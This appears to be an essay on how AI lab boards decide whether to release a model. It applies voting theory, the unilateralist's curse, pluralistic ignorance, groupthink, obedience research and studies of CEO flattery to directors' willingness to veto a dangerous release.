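In the volunteer's dilemma, every director knows the release is harmful. A director who only suspects it has to decide how much weight to give her colleagues' views. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) studies this problem for juries that must reach a unanimous verdict. One juror can block a conviction, as one director with a veto can block a release, and convicting an innocent defendant corresponds to releasing a dangerous model.

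Suppose that before seeing any evidence, all five directors think the model is as likely to be safe as dangerous. Each then privately receives a good or bad signal, for example from reading part of the test results, and the signal is right 70% of the time. One director gets a bad signal. Based on that signal alone, the model has a 30% chance of being safe.

Her veto matters only if the other four all approve, because otherwise somebody else has blocked the release. She should ask, then, what she would believe if all four approved. If they approve only on good signals, there are four good signals against her bad one. Each good signal multiplies the odds of safety by 7/3 and each bad one divides them by the same amount, which leaves odds of (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1. The model is then about 93% likely to be safe, and she approves it despite her doubts.

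She is assuming that the other four voted on their own signals, but they may have reasoned exactly as she did. If each of them would have approved whatever signal she got herself, the first director learns nothing from their approvals, and the chance that the model is safe is still 30%. If each would have approved half the time on a bad signal, the chance is about 56%. In the worst case, all five directors get bad signals and approve anyway because each trusts the others.

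When directors take this into account, they settle somewhere in between. If releasing a dangerous model and blocking a safe one are equally bad, a director with a bad signal approves about 58% of the time in the symmetric equilibrium. The board then releases 18% of dangerous models and blocks 49% of safe ones. If three of five votes were enough for approval, directors would do best to vote on their own signals, and the board would make each mistake about 16% of the time. This matches Feddersen and Pesendorfer's conclusion that unanimity can lead to a high probability of both kinds of error. They also found that a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent defendant.

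A 93% chance that the model is safe still leaves a 7% chance that it is dangerous, which is far too high if the danger is a catastrophe. On these figures, the director should veto if a dangerous release would be more than about 13 times as bad as blocking a safe one, and defer to the others otherwise. If every director vetoes on any bad signal, the board releases only 0.24% of dangerous models, because all five signals would have to be wrong. If a dangerous release is more than 69 times as bad, even five good signals would not justify approval, since they leave a 1.4% chance of danger, and the board should ask for better tests before anyone votes.

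The 93% also holds only if the signals are independent, but four approvals may all come from one optimistic summary by managers. In that case they count as one good signal, and combined with the one bad signal, they give a 50% chance of safety. A director who has read something the others haven't, or spoken to an engineer they haven't met, has more reason to trust her doubt than a simple vote count would give her.

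People do vote against their own evidence in this way. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) had groups of three or six people make a jury-like decision under a majority or unanimity rule, with or without discussion beforehand. Under unanimity, a large fraction of those whose own information pointed to innocence voted for the equivalent of conviction. The theory described individual votes well but group decisions less accurately.

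Directors can also talk before they vote, which the basic model leaves out. If they all want the same thing and report their signals honestly, the one with the bad signal learns whether the others' signals were good instead of having to guess from their votes. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* adds communication and mistrials to the model and argues for unanimity. A mistrial resembles a veto that sends a release back for more testing. But Feddersen told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that unanimity seems to promote discussion less than some people had thought. A board could have each director write down her view of the evidence before hearing anyone else's.

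### The case for holding back

A director might also stay silent because a single veto makes it easy for one person to block a good decision. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call the general problem the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the group's action depends on whoever misjudges the situation most. They mainly discuss people who might each do something harmful, such as publishing dangerous research, but they note that the same problem arises when any one person can spoil a joint plan.

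Suppose a model is safe, and each of five directors has an independent 10% chance of wrongly vetoing it. The chance that all five let it through is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the board blocks a sound decision about 41% of the time. With nine directors, that figure rises to 61%. If blocking the model took objections from three of the five directors, the figure would be under 1%. A board can therefore be very unreliable even when each director is fairly reliable, because an objection from the most nervous director is enough to block the model.

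Bostrom and his colleagues conclude that people in this position should be less ready to act on their own judgment than if they were alone. They suggest talking to the others first or, if that is impossible, asking what the group would decide. A director with a bad signal who follows this advice returns to the 93% calculation and its weaknesses.

The argument for not using a veto is strongest when the veto is final. On most boards it isn't, because managers can run more tests and ask again. The lab loses some time and money, but it can still release the model. A dangerous release may be impossible to undo, especially if the lab publishes the model's weights, the numbers that anyone with suitable hardware can use to run it. If the model runs only on the lab's own computers, the lab can withdraw it but can't undo the harm already done.

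If each director has a 50% chance of vetoing a model that really is dangerous, the board misses 3% of dangerous models when one veto is enough and half of them when it takes three. If one model in 100 is dangerous and the rate of false alarms is still 10%, the single veto is the better rule when a dangerous release is more than about 85 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. A catastrophe would easily be that much worse than a month's delay, but an embarrassing product failure might not be.

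Delay can also do harm, because a competitor may release a less careful model in the meantime or a useful medical application may arrive later. Repeated vetoes can turn a delay into a ban. Declining to veto is therefore reasonable for a director who keeps raising an objection that good tests have already resolved.

The argument is much weaker when applied to a first objection to a serious risk. It assumes directors act on their doubts, and the volunteer's dilemma gives reason to think they often won't. At c/b = 0.2, each of five directors vetoes a release she knows is harmful only 33% of the time. Telling such a board to be more modest would correct a problem it may not have. The curse also applies to releases themselves. If several labs could each release a similar dangerous model, the most optimistic lab decides for everybody, and a veto inside that lab may be one of the few things that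 could stop the release.

A board could keep most of the protection of a single veto and avoid most long delays to sound releases by making the veto temporary. For example, one director could delay a release for a month, after which it would go ahead unless a second director also objected. With the same 10% error rate, the board would still delay 41% of sound releases for a month but block only about 8% for longer.

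## Pluralistic ignorance: how directors misread each other's silence

A director can reason carefully about her colleagues' votes and still be wrong about what they believe. On the hypothetical board, all five directors doubt that the model is safe enough to release. If each thinks the other four are satisfied, that is pluralistic ignorance. The release can then go ahead even if every director takes her duty seriously and would object if she thought anyone agreed with her.

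### From fraternity votes to boardrooms

Floyd Allport, an American social psychologist, wrote about an "illusion of universality of opinions" in 1924 and renamed it pluralistic ignorance in a 1931 book with his student Daniel Katz. Katz had surveyed students at Syracuse University. Most white fraternity members said they had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities, but they consistently voted to exclude them. Miller (2023) explains in *A century of pluralistic ignorance* that the students who favoured admission were in the majority but thought they were in the minority.

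For decades, it was mainly sociologists and opinion researchers who took an interest in pluralistic ignorance. Management scholars took it up much later, and Halbesleben and Buckley still described its use in their field as recent in *Pluralistic ignorance* (2004).

The sociologist Robert Merton associated pluralistic ignorance with groups whose members can barely observe each other. In such groups, people judge general opinion by whoever is most visible. Miller mentions a vegetarian student residence where one very strict vegan made support for strict eating rules look stronger than it was. Members of a small group can all see each other, but their behaviour may be misleading because they are all hiding what they feel. A board can have both problems. Its members can all see each other, but often only at meetings, where one confident founder may do most of the talking.

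Miller also points out that people in this state are confident in their mistaken view of the group. A director who is sure she knows what her colleagues think sees no reason to ask them.

### How private doubt turns into shared silence

Suppose managers present good test results and a director has a doubt about them. She doesn't want to raise a false alarm, so she keeps a neutral face while she thinks. Her colleagues have doubts too and do the same. Each of them sees that the others look calm and concludes that they are satisfied, so nobody objects. At the next meeting everyone remembers this, and an objection seems even more out of place.

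Each director knows that her own calm is partly an act, yet she assumes her colleagues' calm is real. One of Miller's two explanations is that people tend to overestimate how much of what they feel is visible to others, which he calls the illusion of transparency. Managers, for example, overestimate how clearly they have given negative feedback, but not how clearly they have given praise. A director who asks whether everyone is comfortable with the testing schedule may believe she has voiced a serious doubt, when her colleagues heard only a question about dates.

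A director may also realise that the others are behaving as she is, but explain their silence differently from her own. In a 1987 experiment by Miller and McFarland, some participants who were confused by an assignment said that fear of embarrassment had kept them from asking for help, but they thought the others hadn't asked because they weren't confused. A director may make the same mistake because she can't feel her colleagues' fear of looking foolish as she feels her own.

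Latané and Darley's smoke experiment, published in 1968, shows how strongly other people's calm can affect behaviour. According to CNM's online psychology textbook, participants completed a questionnaire in a small room, either alone or with two others. The experimenters let white smoke in through a vent and watched through a one-way mirror as it filled the room.

Three quarters of the people alone in the room reported the smoke, but somebody reported it in only three of the eight groups of three. If people in groups had acted independently and been as likely to report it as people alone, about 98% of the groups would have reported it. In another version, the other people in the room were actors who glanced at the smoke, shrugged and carried on writing, and only one of the ten participants reported it. Weird Universe's *The Smoke-Filled Room* quotes the original account, which describes the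 other nine coughing and waving the fumes away from their faces for the full six minutes.

Researchers often cite this experiment as a case of pluralistic ignorance, but it recorded only what people did, not what they thought the others believed. The actors weren't hiding any worries, so pluralistic ignorance could have occurred only in the groups of real participants. Even in those groups, some people may have taken the others' calm as proof that the smoke was harmless, and so no longer had any doubts to hide.

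A 1993 study by Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller asked Princeton students about their own views on drinking and what they believed other students thought. *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* (Schroeder and Prentice, 1998) summarises the results. Students rated themselves as less comfortable with campus drinking than the average student, which cannot be true of students on average. They also rated themselves as less comfortable than their friends, and overestimated how uniformly other students supported drinking.

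Such misreadings can be large. In an earlier survey by Perkins and Berkowitz, which Schroeder and Prentice also describe, fewer than 20% of students personally endorsed either of the two most permissive statements about drinking, but over 60% chose one of them as the general attitude on campus.

Prentice and Miller interviewed students in September and again in December. *Coevolutionary Dynamics of Actions and Opinions in Social Networks* (2022) reports that by December the men's private attitudes had moved towards the drinking culture they imagined, while the women mostly kept their own views but felt alienated. A director who stays silent for several months could likewise come to share a confidence that her colleagues never had. The board would then actually agree, and asking the directors what they thought would no longer reveal the mistake. This outcome isn't inevitable, since the male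 students in Schroeder and Prentice's study instead lowered their estimate of how comfortable others were with drinking.

### Evidence from company boards

The most direct evidence on directors comes from *Pluralistic ignorance in corporate boards and firms' strategic persistence* (Westphal and Bednar, 2005), a study of why boards stick with failing strategies. Westphal and Bednar surveyed outside directors, who are not company executives, at medium-sized American companies. The sample covered more than 200 public corporations, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review.

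They argue that when a company performs badly, outside directors tend to underestimate how many of their colleagues share their concerns about its strategy. A director who thinks she is alone is less likely to raise her concerns at a meeting. If enough directors hold back, the board is less likely to change the strategy. The survey results supported this explanation.

Testing for pluralistic ignorance requires measuring both what each director thinks and what she believes the others think. *The Illusion of Disapproval*, a study of attitudes to tattooed teachers, uses this comparison to distinguish pluralistic ignorance from the wider study of how perceived norms affect people. Suppose five directors rate their own concern about a release from 1 to 10, with an average of 7, while their guesses about their colleagues average 4. The directors have underestimated their colleagues' concern by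 an average of three points. The gap has to hold across the group, because one director who rates herself at 9 and her colleagues at 3 may be right about them.

Many studies outside boardrooms score each person by the difference between the rating they give themselves and the rating they give their peers. *I Want to but I Won't*, a study of paternity leave in Japan, points out that this score can hide important differences. A director who puts herself at 9 and her colleagues at 7 has the same two-point gap as one who puts herself at 6 and them at 4. But the first knows she has allies, and the second probably thinks she has none.

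Westphal and Bednar also examined friendship and similarity among outside directors, and Westphal told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that pluralistic ignorance was most likely on boards with few friendships and with differences in gender, education and work background. The psychologist Benoît Monin found this thought-provoking because people usually blame silence on groups that are too close. Friends may be more willing to say what they really think, perhaps outside the meeting. But the Princeton students misjudged their friends too, so friendship protects only partially.

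A director who is friends with the chief executive may be less willing to object to his plans because doing so is more awkward, whereas friendship with another outside director may help her find an ally. Kim and Lee (2018), in *Friends in the Boardroom*, found that outside directors rarely dissented, and that those with social ties to the chief executive did so even less.

These results are survey correlations, so they can't establish what caused a director's silence. A director who kept quiet out of fear of the chief executive might prefer to say that nobody else seemed concerned. Causation could also run the other way. If a board keeps its strategy for some other reason, each director may infer that the others like it. A stronger test would be to correct randomly chosen directors' beliefs about their colleagues' views and measure whether they then spoke up more.

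*Pluralistic ignorance and the persistence of positive analyst reactions to repurchase plans* (2010) later extended the explanation from boards to financial analysts, who kept responding favourably when companies announced plans to buy back their own shares. The effect was weaker among analysts who communicated often. This supports the general mechanism, but the study can't replicate the result for boards because analysts don't vote together.

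Surveys also show that many directors find it hard to disagree. Malenko's paper on communication within boards cites a 1989 survey in which 49% of directors felt inhibited about taking a minority position, partly because they feared looking incompetent or uninformed. One director who had approved a controversial loan said "it's hard to sit in a room and disagree with people you respect". FM magazine's *What to do if your board is too friendly* (2019) reports a survey from that year in which 43% of directors found it difficult to express a dissenting view. PwC (2019), which surveyed more than 700 directors of public companies, describes boards as proud of their collegiality and unwilling to criticise members openly. These figures measure reluctance to dissent and don't show whether the directors misjudged their colleagues.

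In the 1990s, a Denver group called PEERS wanted to supply drug users with clean needles to prevent the spread of HIV, but the city council refused to legalize this. One outspoken PEERS board member proposed doing it anyway. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, vice president Mary Seawell and seven other board members were uncomfortable with breaking the law, yet they sat through months of meetings about how to do it. "I'd look around and no one was saying, 'We can't do that,'" Seawell recalled. When she finally objected, several others quickly agreed.

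An AI lab's board could be more prone to pluralistic ignorance than the boards in Westphal and Bednar's survey. Everyone on a board can see poor profits, so a worried director has some reason to think her colleagues have noticed them too. The danger of a new model is harder to see, and she may think only she has spotted it. A board that includes a machine-learning researcher, a banker and a former official may also have the differences in background that Westphal described. But public arguments about AI safety give directors a subject to discuss, and they may find it easier to voice doubts at a lab whose stated mission is safety.

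### Telling it apart from agreement, fear and groupthink

A silent board may have no doubts, or its members may have doubts and be afraid to voice them. The silence may also reflect groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's term for poor decisions by close groups that value agreement above examining alternatives. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know what each director thought, what she believed her colleagues thought, and how she reacted when she learned what they actually thought.

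| Reason for silence | Her own view | What she thinks her colleagues believe | Effect of learning their real views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralistic ignorance | She has doubts | She wrongly thinks most are satisfied | She becomes more willing to object |
| Real agreement | She is satisfied | She rightly thinks most are satisfied | None |
| Fear of retaliation | She has doubts | She may know that others have doubts | She stays silent unless numbers protect her |
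| Waiting for a colleague to object | She has doubts | She thinks others have doubts too | She may keep waiting |
| Groupthink | She has dismissed her doubts or never formed any | She thinks everyone agrees | Small, unless somebody reopens the question |

An anonymous poll would distinguish real agreement from the other explanations if directors still had doubts to report. It wouldn't separate misreading from fear, because a mistaken director and a frightened one might both admit a doubt anonymously. But if the results show directors that four of five colleagues are worried, and they still say nothing in front of the chief executive, fear is the better explanation. The fear may be justified, since Kim and Lee found that outside directors who opposed the chief executive ran a high risk of losing their seats the following year.

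Groupthink is harder to separate from pluralistic ignorance because Janis listed an illusion of unanimity among the symptoms of groupthink, and Miller treats that illusion as a form of pluralistic ignorance. But if closeness causes the silence, as groupthink implies, boards full of friends should do worse, whereas Westphal and Bednar found that friendship among outside directors made misreading less likely. Collecting written views before a meeting would also help tell the two apart, because a director affected by groupthink might have few doubts to write down.

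Directors' later recollections are much weaker evidence. If a model harms people, the lab's directors will have a reason to remember that they were worried all along and thought nobody else was. Notes and messages from before the release would be more convincing, especially if they recorded both a director's own worries and whether that director thought the others shared them.

### Why misreading does more harm under majority rule

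On a majority-rule board of five, a worried director who speaks first needs two allies. Suppose colleagues who share her doubts will join her once she objects, but nobody else will speak first. If she thinks each of the other four has an independent 10% chance of sharing her doubts, her estimated chance of finding at least two allies is about 5%, and if she thinks each has a 50% chance, it is about 69%. In the example, all four share her doubts, so she would certainly succeed.

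If the burden of objecting is a fifth as large as the benefit she sees in stopping the release, a director should object when her chance of success is above 20%. That requires her to think each colleague is at least about 21% likely to share her doubts. Below that, even a director who is certain the model is dangerous has no selfish reason to object. On a committee of three, where she needs one ally out of two, the same guess that each colleague is 10% likely to share her doubts gives her a 19% chance of success. Smaller committees should therefore be less sensitive to directors underestimating each other's doubts.

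A director who can veto a release alone doesn't have to make this calculation, because her objection succeeds whether or not anyone agrees. Believing that she is the only one worried may even make her more likely to veto. In the volunteer's dilemma, directors hold back partly because a colleague might veto the release for them. This director expects no one else to do it, so she always vetoes if she trusts her own judgment.

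Misreading can still stop her by weakening that trust. Suppose again that each director's private signal about the model is right 70% of the time. If a director's own signal indicates danger but she takes her four colleagues' calm to mean that theirs indicate safety, she lowers her estimate of the chance of danger from 70% to 7%. In this example, all five signals actually indicate danger, so the chance is 98.6%.

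Stopping the release now seems to her worth only about a tenth as much as before. If her loss from vetoing it would have been a fifth of the original benefit, that loss is now almost twice the benefit she sees, so she lets the release go ahead. If her loss would have been only a fiftieth of the original benefit, she still vetoes. Misreading other directors' silence therefore matters most when a director is moderately worried and has a good deal to lose.

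She may also fear becoming isolated. Blocking four colleagues who appear confident seems more likely to damage her standing than blocking four who look uneasy, so misreading them can make her expect to lose more by blocking, as well as gain less. Under majority rule, she faces the same two problems and also needs allies.

This comparison rests on how the rules work, and Westphal and Bednar's evidence doesn't settle it. American boards usually decide by majority, so the survey is consistent with the claim that misreading is harmful under majority rule but provides little evidence about directors with a veto. The argument also assumes that a director with a veto knows she has one. If she thinks she needs support before using it, she is in much the same position as a director under majority rule.

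### What breaks the silence

Schroeder and Prentice tested whether people behave differently once they know about this kind of misreading. In September, they randomly assigned 452 first-year Princeton students to one of two kinds of discussion about alcohol, held with their residential groups. One kind explained that students overestimate each other's comfort with drinking and invited them to discuss why. The other covered how to make responsible personal decisions.

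Four to six months later, about 140 of the students answered questions about their drinking. Those who had learned about pluralistic ignorance reported an average of 3.1 drinks a week, compared with about 5 in the comparison group. The difference was barely statistically significant, and the drinking was self-reported. But the follow-up didn't mention the earlier discussions, and no student reported connecting the two.

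Estimates of other students' comfort with drinking became more accurate by about the same amount in both groups, so better estimates couldn't explain why the group that had discussed pluralistic ignorance drank less. In the comparison group, students who feared disapproval drank more if they thought other students were comfortable with drinking. The other group didn't show this pattern. Schroeder and Prentice concluded that discussing pluralistic ignorance had weakened the pressure to conform. This suggests some value in teaching directors about pluralistic ignorance before any dispute arises, which Westphal also recommends.

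Other evidence on the effects of revealing people's true views is mixed. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), a paper on groups of AI agents, describes earlier experiments with people as producing rapid changes in behaviour. Miller is more cautious, noting that people usually correct only part of their mistake because they have to accept that what they saw misled them. In one study he reviews, correcting students' beliefs about their peers' risky sexual behaviour led women to report fewer partners and men to report more condom use. Neither group reported more conversations about safe sex, though this was one of the goals they had set themselves. Objecting in a board meeting is probably more like having one of these awkward conversations than like the behaviours that changed.

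A private poll avoids this difficulty because nobody has to speak. Before managers make their recommendation, the board's secretary could ask each director whether she would delay the release and how many of her colleagues she thinks would. If four directors would delay it and the average guess is one, the chair can read out both numbers. Westphal suggests something similar, in which directors anonymously write down the pros and cons of a strategy and a leader reads them aloud. On a board of five, colleagues may recognise who wrote what, but no one has to speak first.

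Polls should help most under majority rule. Miller distinguishes several fears that keep people from acting on their views, including the fear that acting would be useless and the fear of defying the majority's wishes. Learning that three of five directors want a delay removes both. It helps less when a director fears a rebuke from one powerful person, who may still rebuke her.

Sessions without executives address that fear more directly because the chief executive isn't there to listen. They help less if each director mainly wants to avoid looking ignorant in front of the others. PwC's *Unpacking board culture* warns that directors may save their concerns for these sessions and rely on a lead director who may never pass them on. To prevent this, the board would need to end such a session with a recorded request or a vote.

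One person speaking first can be enough, as it was at PEERS. Schroeder and Prentice cite Solomon Asch's conformity experiments as showing that even one alternative view in a group sharply reduces the pressure to conform. The first objection also shows the other directors that a colleague has doubts, which they couldn't have learned from calm faces. A private call before the meeting can do the same. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and director of OpenAI, sounded out fellow directors before the board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023.

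Boards can make it easier for a director to be the first to voice doubts. Corporate Board Member's *Breaking The Echo Chamber* recommends asking the newest directors to speak before the longest-serving ones, interviewing directors one at a time, and not having the same person dissent every time. Westphal suggests appointing a devil's advocate to argue against the plan. This brings out arguments that nobody else would make, but everyone knows the advocate is playing a part, so her objections reveal little about what she or anyone else believes. Boards that appoint one should therefore also poll directors on their actual views.

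A board may need to repeat these steps. *The evolution of pluralistic ignorance* (2024) presents a mathematical model of group discussion. In the model, most people overcome the misreading by the end of a meeting if they don't imitate each other too readily, but it returns at the start of the next meeting because everybody is silent again. Unlike the strangers in the model, directors can remember who agreed with them last month, but they may not know what those colleagues think of a different AI model or a new set of test results.

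### When disclosure backfires

Revealing private views encourages objections only if directors have underestimated how many colleagues share their doubts, and they may have overestimated it instead. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* compared people's beliefs about others' opinions with actual opinion in 11 countries. In seven, people underestimated how many others thought humans were the main cause of climate change, by about 12 percentage points in Brazil. In the other four, they overestimated it, by about 17 points in China. Publishing the true figure in those four countries would show people who hold that view that fewer others agree with them than they thought.

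A poll of a five-member board might reveal that four directors really do support the release. Under majority rule, the fifth then knows she must change two minds to win, and she may give up. That could be a reasonable response to accurate information, but the board then doesn't hear an objection that might have persuaded someone if she had raised it before the count. If she can veto the release alone, she still has that power after the poll, but she has more reason to doubt herself and a clearer idea of how isolated she would be.

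Disclosure can also cause open conflict. After Seawell objected at PEERS, the quarrel with the other members marked the start of the organisation's collapse. The board avoided a plan that almost nobody wanted, but doing so might have been less damaging if the members had compared their views before spending months on the details.

A poll also counts people without recording their evidence, and the one doubter may know something that the four supporters don't. If the chair asks for reasons along with the votes, and has the reasons read out before the totals, the directors hear the doubter's evidence before anyone knows that she is outnumbered.

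## Deference to founders and groupthink on boards

A private poll will reveal no doubts if the five directors have talked each other into real confidence by the time of the vote. In other cases, a director still has a doubt but sets it aside because the founder who runs the lab is sure of himself. This is deference, which means accepting another person's judgment over one's own because of that person's standing, knowledge or power.

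### Boards with no doubt left to reveal

In *Behavioral finance in corporate governance*, Morck (2008) recounts that Irving Janis blamed groupthink for the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, the attack on Pearl Harbor and American failures in Korea and Vietnam. Janis thought the people involved had an urge to conform to what their group expected. He suggested that groups might resist groupthink by assigning some members to criticise, keeping the leader impartial, and having several groups study the same question separately.

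These remedies suggest which conditions worried him, and those conditions could easily arise on an AI lab's board. The chief executive presents the release and recommends it, so the leader isn't impartial. Nobody in the meeting has the job of finding fault. All five directors read the same summary, and no second group reads the raw test results.

Directors affected by groupthink, unlike those who merely misread each other, might sincerely say in a secret ballot that the model is safe, and the chair would take the result as good news. Changing the decision rule wouldn't help either, because a director without doubts has no reason to use a veto. The doubt would have to come from outside, for example from a second team that receives the test results without being told what the first team concluded.

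A board could check itself for groupthink by asking directors to write down their risk estimates several times before a decision. If the average falls from 20% to 2% in a month with no new test results, the directors have probably been influencing each other. That may be reasonable if one of them made a good argument, so the chair could ask what the argument was.

Janis's cases are weak evidence that groupthink causes failure, because everyone already knew the decisions had gone badly. Someone who searches the records of a disaster for signs of conformity will usually find some, and might find as many in the records of a success. A better test would include decisions that turned out well, and would rate each group's decision process before anyone knew the result.

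Group polarization is a related idea that is easier to measure. A group's decision tends to be more extreme than its members' starting positions, in the direction they already leaned. If four of five directors lean towards a release, most of the arguments they hear in the meeting will favour it, and each director may hear a few that are new to them. *Group Polarization in Board Decisions About CEO Compensation* (Zhu, 2014) applied the idea to chief executives' pay, and Zhu had earlier applied it to the prices boards pay for acquisitions.

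Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Group Polarization in Board Decisions about Strategic Change*, compared how much Chinese listed companies changed strategy when their performance declined between 2008 and 2018 with how much change their directors had previously experienced in similar periods. Boards whose directors were used to large changes made even larger ones, and boards used to small changes made even smaller ones. The effect was weaker on boards with a higher proportion of women and on boards with more power relative to the chief executive.

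The data can't fully separate the effects of discussion from those of recruitment, since a company that wants drastic change may choose directors who have seen it before. The study is still relevant because it found shifts in both directions. A board of people who have watched many launches go well might become bolder as it talks, while a board of safety researchers might become more cautious than any member was at the start. Adding directors who lean the same way would then make the problem worse.

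### Why a director gives way

A director may defer to a founder because the founder knows more. Economists describe a similar pattern as an information cascade, in which people copy somebody who is already informed. Morck gives the example of people choosing a crowded restaurant because they assume its food is better. Copying the founder saves a director the time it takes to study a safety report, but if four directors do it, all five votes reflect only the founder's opinion.

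Gratitude is another reason directors defer to founders. The Higgs Report, a British review of corporate governance that Morck cites, found that chief executives had recruited almost half of supposedly independent directors through personal contacts or friendship, and that only 4% of directors had been formally interviewed. A director recruited this way may meet all the company's rules on independence and still feel indebted to the founder. She may not notice the feeling, because people are good at finding principled reasons for what they already want to do.

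The company may also depend on the founder. If its best researchers would leave with him and its investors would lose confidence, driving him out over one release could leave the directors supervising a much weaker lab. They may consider this even if he never threatens to resign. A director who expects his departure to ruin the company may lose more than she gains by vetoing a harmful release, in which case she has no selfish reason to veto it, even if she is the only person who can.

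The reasons directors defer to a founder call for different remedies. Independent tests would help a director who defers because she lacks information, but would do little for one who feels indebted to the founder. Having other directors or an outside body choose board members would reduce that sense of obligation. Neither remedy would help much if the lab would collapse without its founder, though a plan for replacing him might.

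### Obedience in Milgram's laboratory

Morck thinks a deeper cause is that people feel good about obeying authority. His main evidence is a series of experiments that the psychologist Stanley Milgram began at Yale in 1961. Ordinary residents of New Haven answered advertisements and acted as "teachers". The experimenter told them to give a "learner" an electric shock for each wrong answer and to raise the voltage every time. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake.

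Every participant continued to 135 volts. Around 20% stopped at about the point when the learner demanded to be let go. A little over 60% continued to 450 volts, well past labels warning of severe danger. Milgram then varied the setup in several ways, and Morck matched some of the changes to features of boards.

| Change to the experiment | Result | Counterpart on a board |
|---|---|---|
| Two fellow teachers refuse to go on, one at 150 volts and one at 210 | Obedience falls sharply | Independent directors who object |
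| Two experimenters disagree at 150 volts about whether to continue | Every participant stops | A chair who isn't the chief executive |
| The experimenter gives orders by telephone | Obedience falls to about a third of its usual level | Committees that meet without the chief executive |
| The teacher must hold the learner's hands on the shock plate | 30% go to the maximum | Directors who must face the people at risk |

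Open disagreement between two authorities had the largest effect. This suggests that on an AI lab's board, an independent chair who publicly questions the founder's plan might weaken deference to the founder more than several ordinary directors who look uneasy. But the two experimenters appeared to have equal standing. A chair whom the founder chose, and who understands less about the models, may not seem like a rival authority.

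When the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, some participants secretly gave weaker shocks and assured him that they were obeying. A director who is worried about a release can similarly avoid a confrontation by asking to postpone the vote because she is travelling. This may delay the release for a week, but her colleagues learn nothing about her doubts and may take her excuse to mean that she has none.

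Milgram also described an "agentic shift", in which people feel responsible to the person giving orders but not for what he orders. A director affected by diffusion of responsibility feels that objecting is only partly her job, whereas one who has made the agentic shift may feel a strong duty and believe that she fulfils it by supporting the founder. Telling the second director to take her duties more seriously could make her more loyal to him. It would be clearer to tell her that her job is to check a particular claim he has made.

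Morck accepts that participants may have obeyed the experimenter partly because they could reasonably assume that a Yale scientist knew the shocks were safe, but he gives several reasons to doubt that this is the full explanation. Participants interviewed afterwards mostly talked about loyalty and keeping their word. In a 1976 version of the experiment, schoolboys obeyed at similar rates when told to set a noise machine to a level that supposedly carried a 50% risk of damaging their own hearing. Morck also points to Janis's studies of political disasters and to the way apes obey a dominant member of their troop.

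A boardroom differs greatly from Milgram's laboratory, in ways that should make directors less obedient than his participants. Directors can dismiss a chief executive, while the participants had no authority over the experimenter. Directors also have weeks to think, and can take advice and look up their powers. But Milgram's participants obeyed more when the learner was further away, and the people whom a dangerous model might harm are usually far away from the directors and unknown to them.

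Evidence from real companies supports parts of the argument. Morck cites a 1988 study in which boards with more independent directors were more likely to replace the chief executive after poor results. His own 1989 work found that chief executives who were also president and chair were less likely than others to lose their jobs after poor results. But researchers had found no consistent link between independent directors and a company's long-run performance. The Higgs figures suggest that many "independent" directors may not have been independent. Replacing a failing chief executive is also easier to justify than stopping a successful one from releasing a product.

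Adding outside directors may even strengthen a founder's position. Morck reports an argument by Adams and colleagues that a chief executive who is the only insider on the board can most easily control how it sees an issue, because no other director knows enough to contradict him. This is a reason to give the head of safety testing a seat on the board, or at least a regular place at its meetings. She could tell the directors what the founder left out, although she would take a considerable risk if he could dismiss her.

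Teaching directors about obedience might not be enough. Milgram's experiments were famous in the 1960s and 1970s, yet a 1985 review found no sign that participants in later replications were less obedient. The Princeton discussions about drinking had more encouraging results, perhaps because they dealt with a specific mistake students made about one another. Changing who is in the room looks more promising than warning people about obedience.

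### Flattery and the cost of opposing a chief executive

Some directors agree with a chief executive because agreeing helps their careers. In *Set up for a Fall*, Park, Westphal and Stern (2011) tried to measure how this affects the executive's judgment. They surveyed chief executives at a random sample of American public companies with more than $100 million in sales and got 451 usable cases. They also surveyed people who might have flattered those executives, including directors and senior managers at the executives' own companies and at others, and 3,135 replied.

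The survey asked these people how often in the past year they had slightly exaggerated a chief executive's strategic insight when praising him, or agreed with his view when they didn't completely share it. On average, they reported exaggerating 3.64 times and overstating their agreement 3.31 times. One manager recalled congratulating a chief executive on leading his company out of trouble. He suspected that better conditions in the industry were the main reason, "but I didn't mention that".

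Park and colleagues measured overconfidence by subtracting other people's ratings of a chief executive's judgment and leadership from the executive's own ratings. They tracked changes in the company's strategy over the next two years, using figures such as spending on research and advertising, debt, and the range of products. Executives who received more flattery were more overconfident (a correlation of 0.24), and their companies changed strategy less (−0.29). Squaring these correlations shows that flattery accounted for about 6% of the variation in overconfidence and 8% of the variation in strategic change. The effects are modest, but statistical tests suggest they are unlikely to be due to chance.

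The most important pattern was in companies that were doing badly, where overconfidence linked to flattery was associated with a weaker response to poor results. These companies also tended to go on performing poorly, and flattered executives were eventually more likely to lose their jobs. The study can't prove that flattery caused these outcomes, but it did account for several other explanations. For instance, other managers and directors did not rate the flattered executives as less able than the rest.

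Flattered executives also received negative information about their companies as often as other executives did. If flattery distorted their decisions, it probably did so by changing how they interpreted bad news. An AI lab's founder might likewise receive every worrying test result and still trust his own judgment because it has been right before. A rule that all test results must reach the chief executive would then help, but the directors would need to see the results too.

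The study is also limited as evidence about boards because most of the potential flatterers worked at other companies. The results depend mainly on praise from outside the chief executive's management team, and much of it came from outside his board. A founder who is a celebrity in his industry could therefore remain overconfident even if his directors were frank with him. The standard measures of board independence, such as having a separate chair, did not reliably predict how much flattery an executive received or how much his company changed. Companies changed more when their chief executives had sought strategic advice from people who weren't their friends or who came from different professional backgrounds.

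Westphal and Stern, as summarised by Park and colleagues, found that flattering a chief executive made him more likely to recommend the flatterer for a seat on another board. Opposing him may make him less likely to do so. *Keeping Directors In Line* (Westphal and Khanna, 2003) examined whether directors who took part in reforms that increased boards' control over management were punished informally through social distancing, in which other members of the business elite keep their distance from them. Such a punishment could discourage dissent more widely than dismissal does, because a director can also face it on her other boards and it can affect anyone who hears about it.

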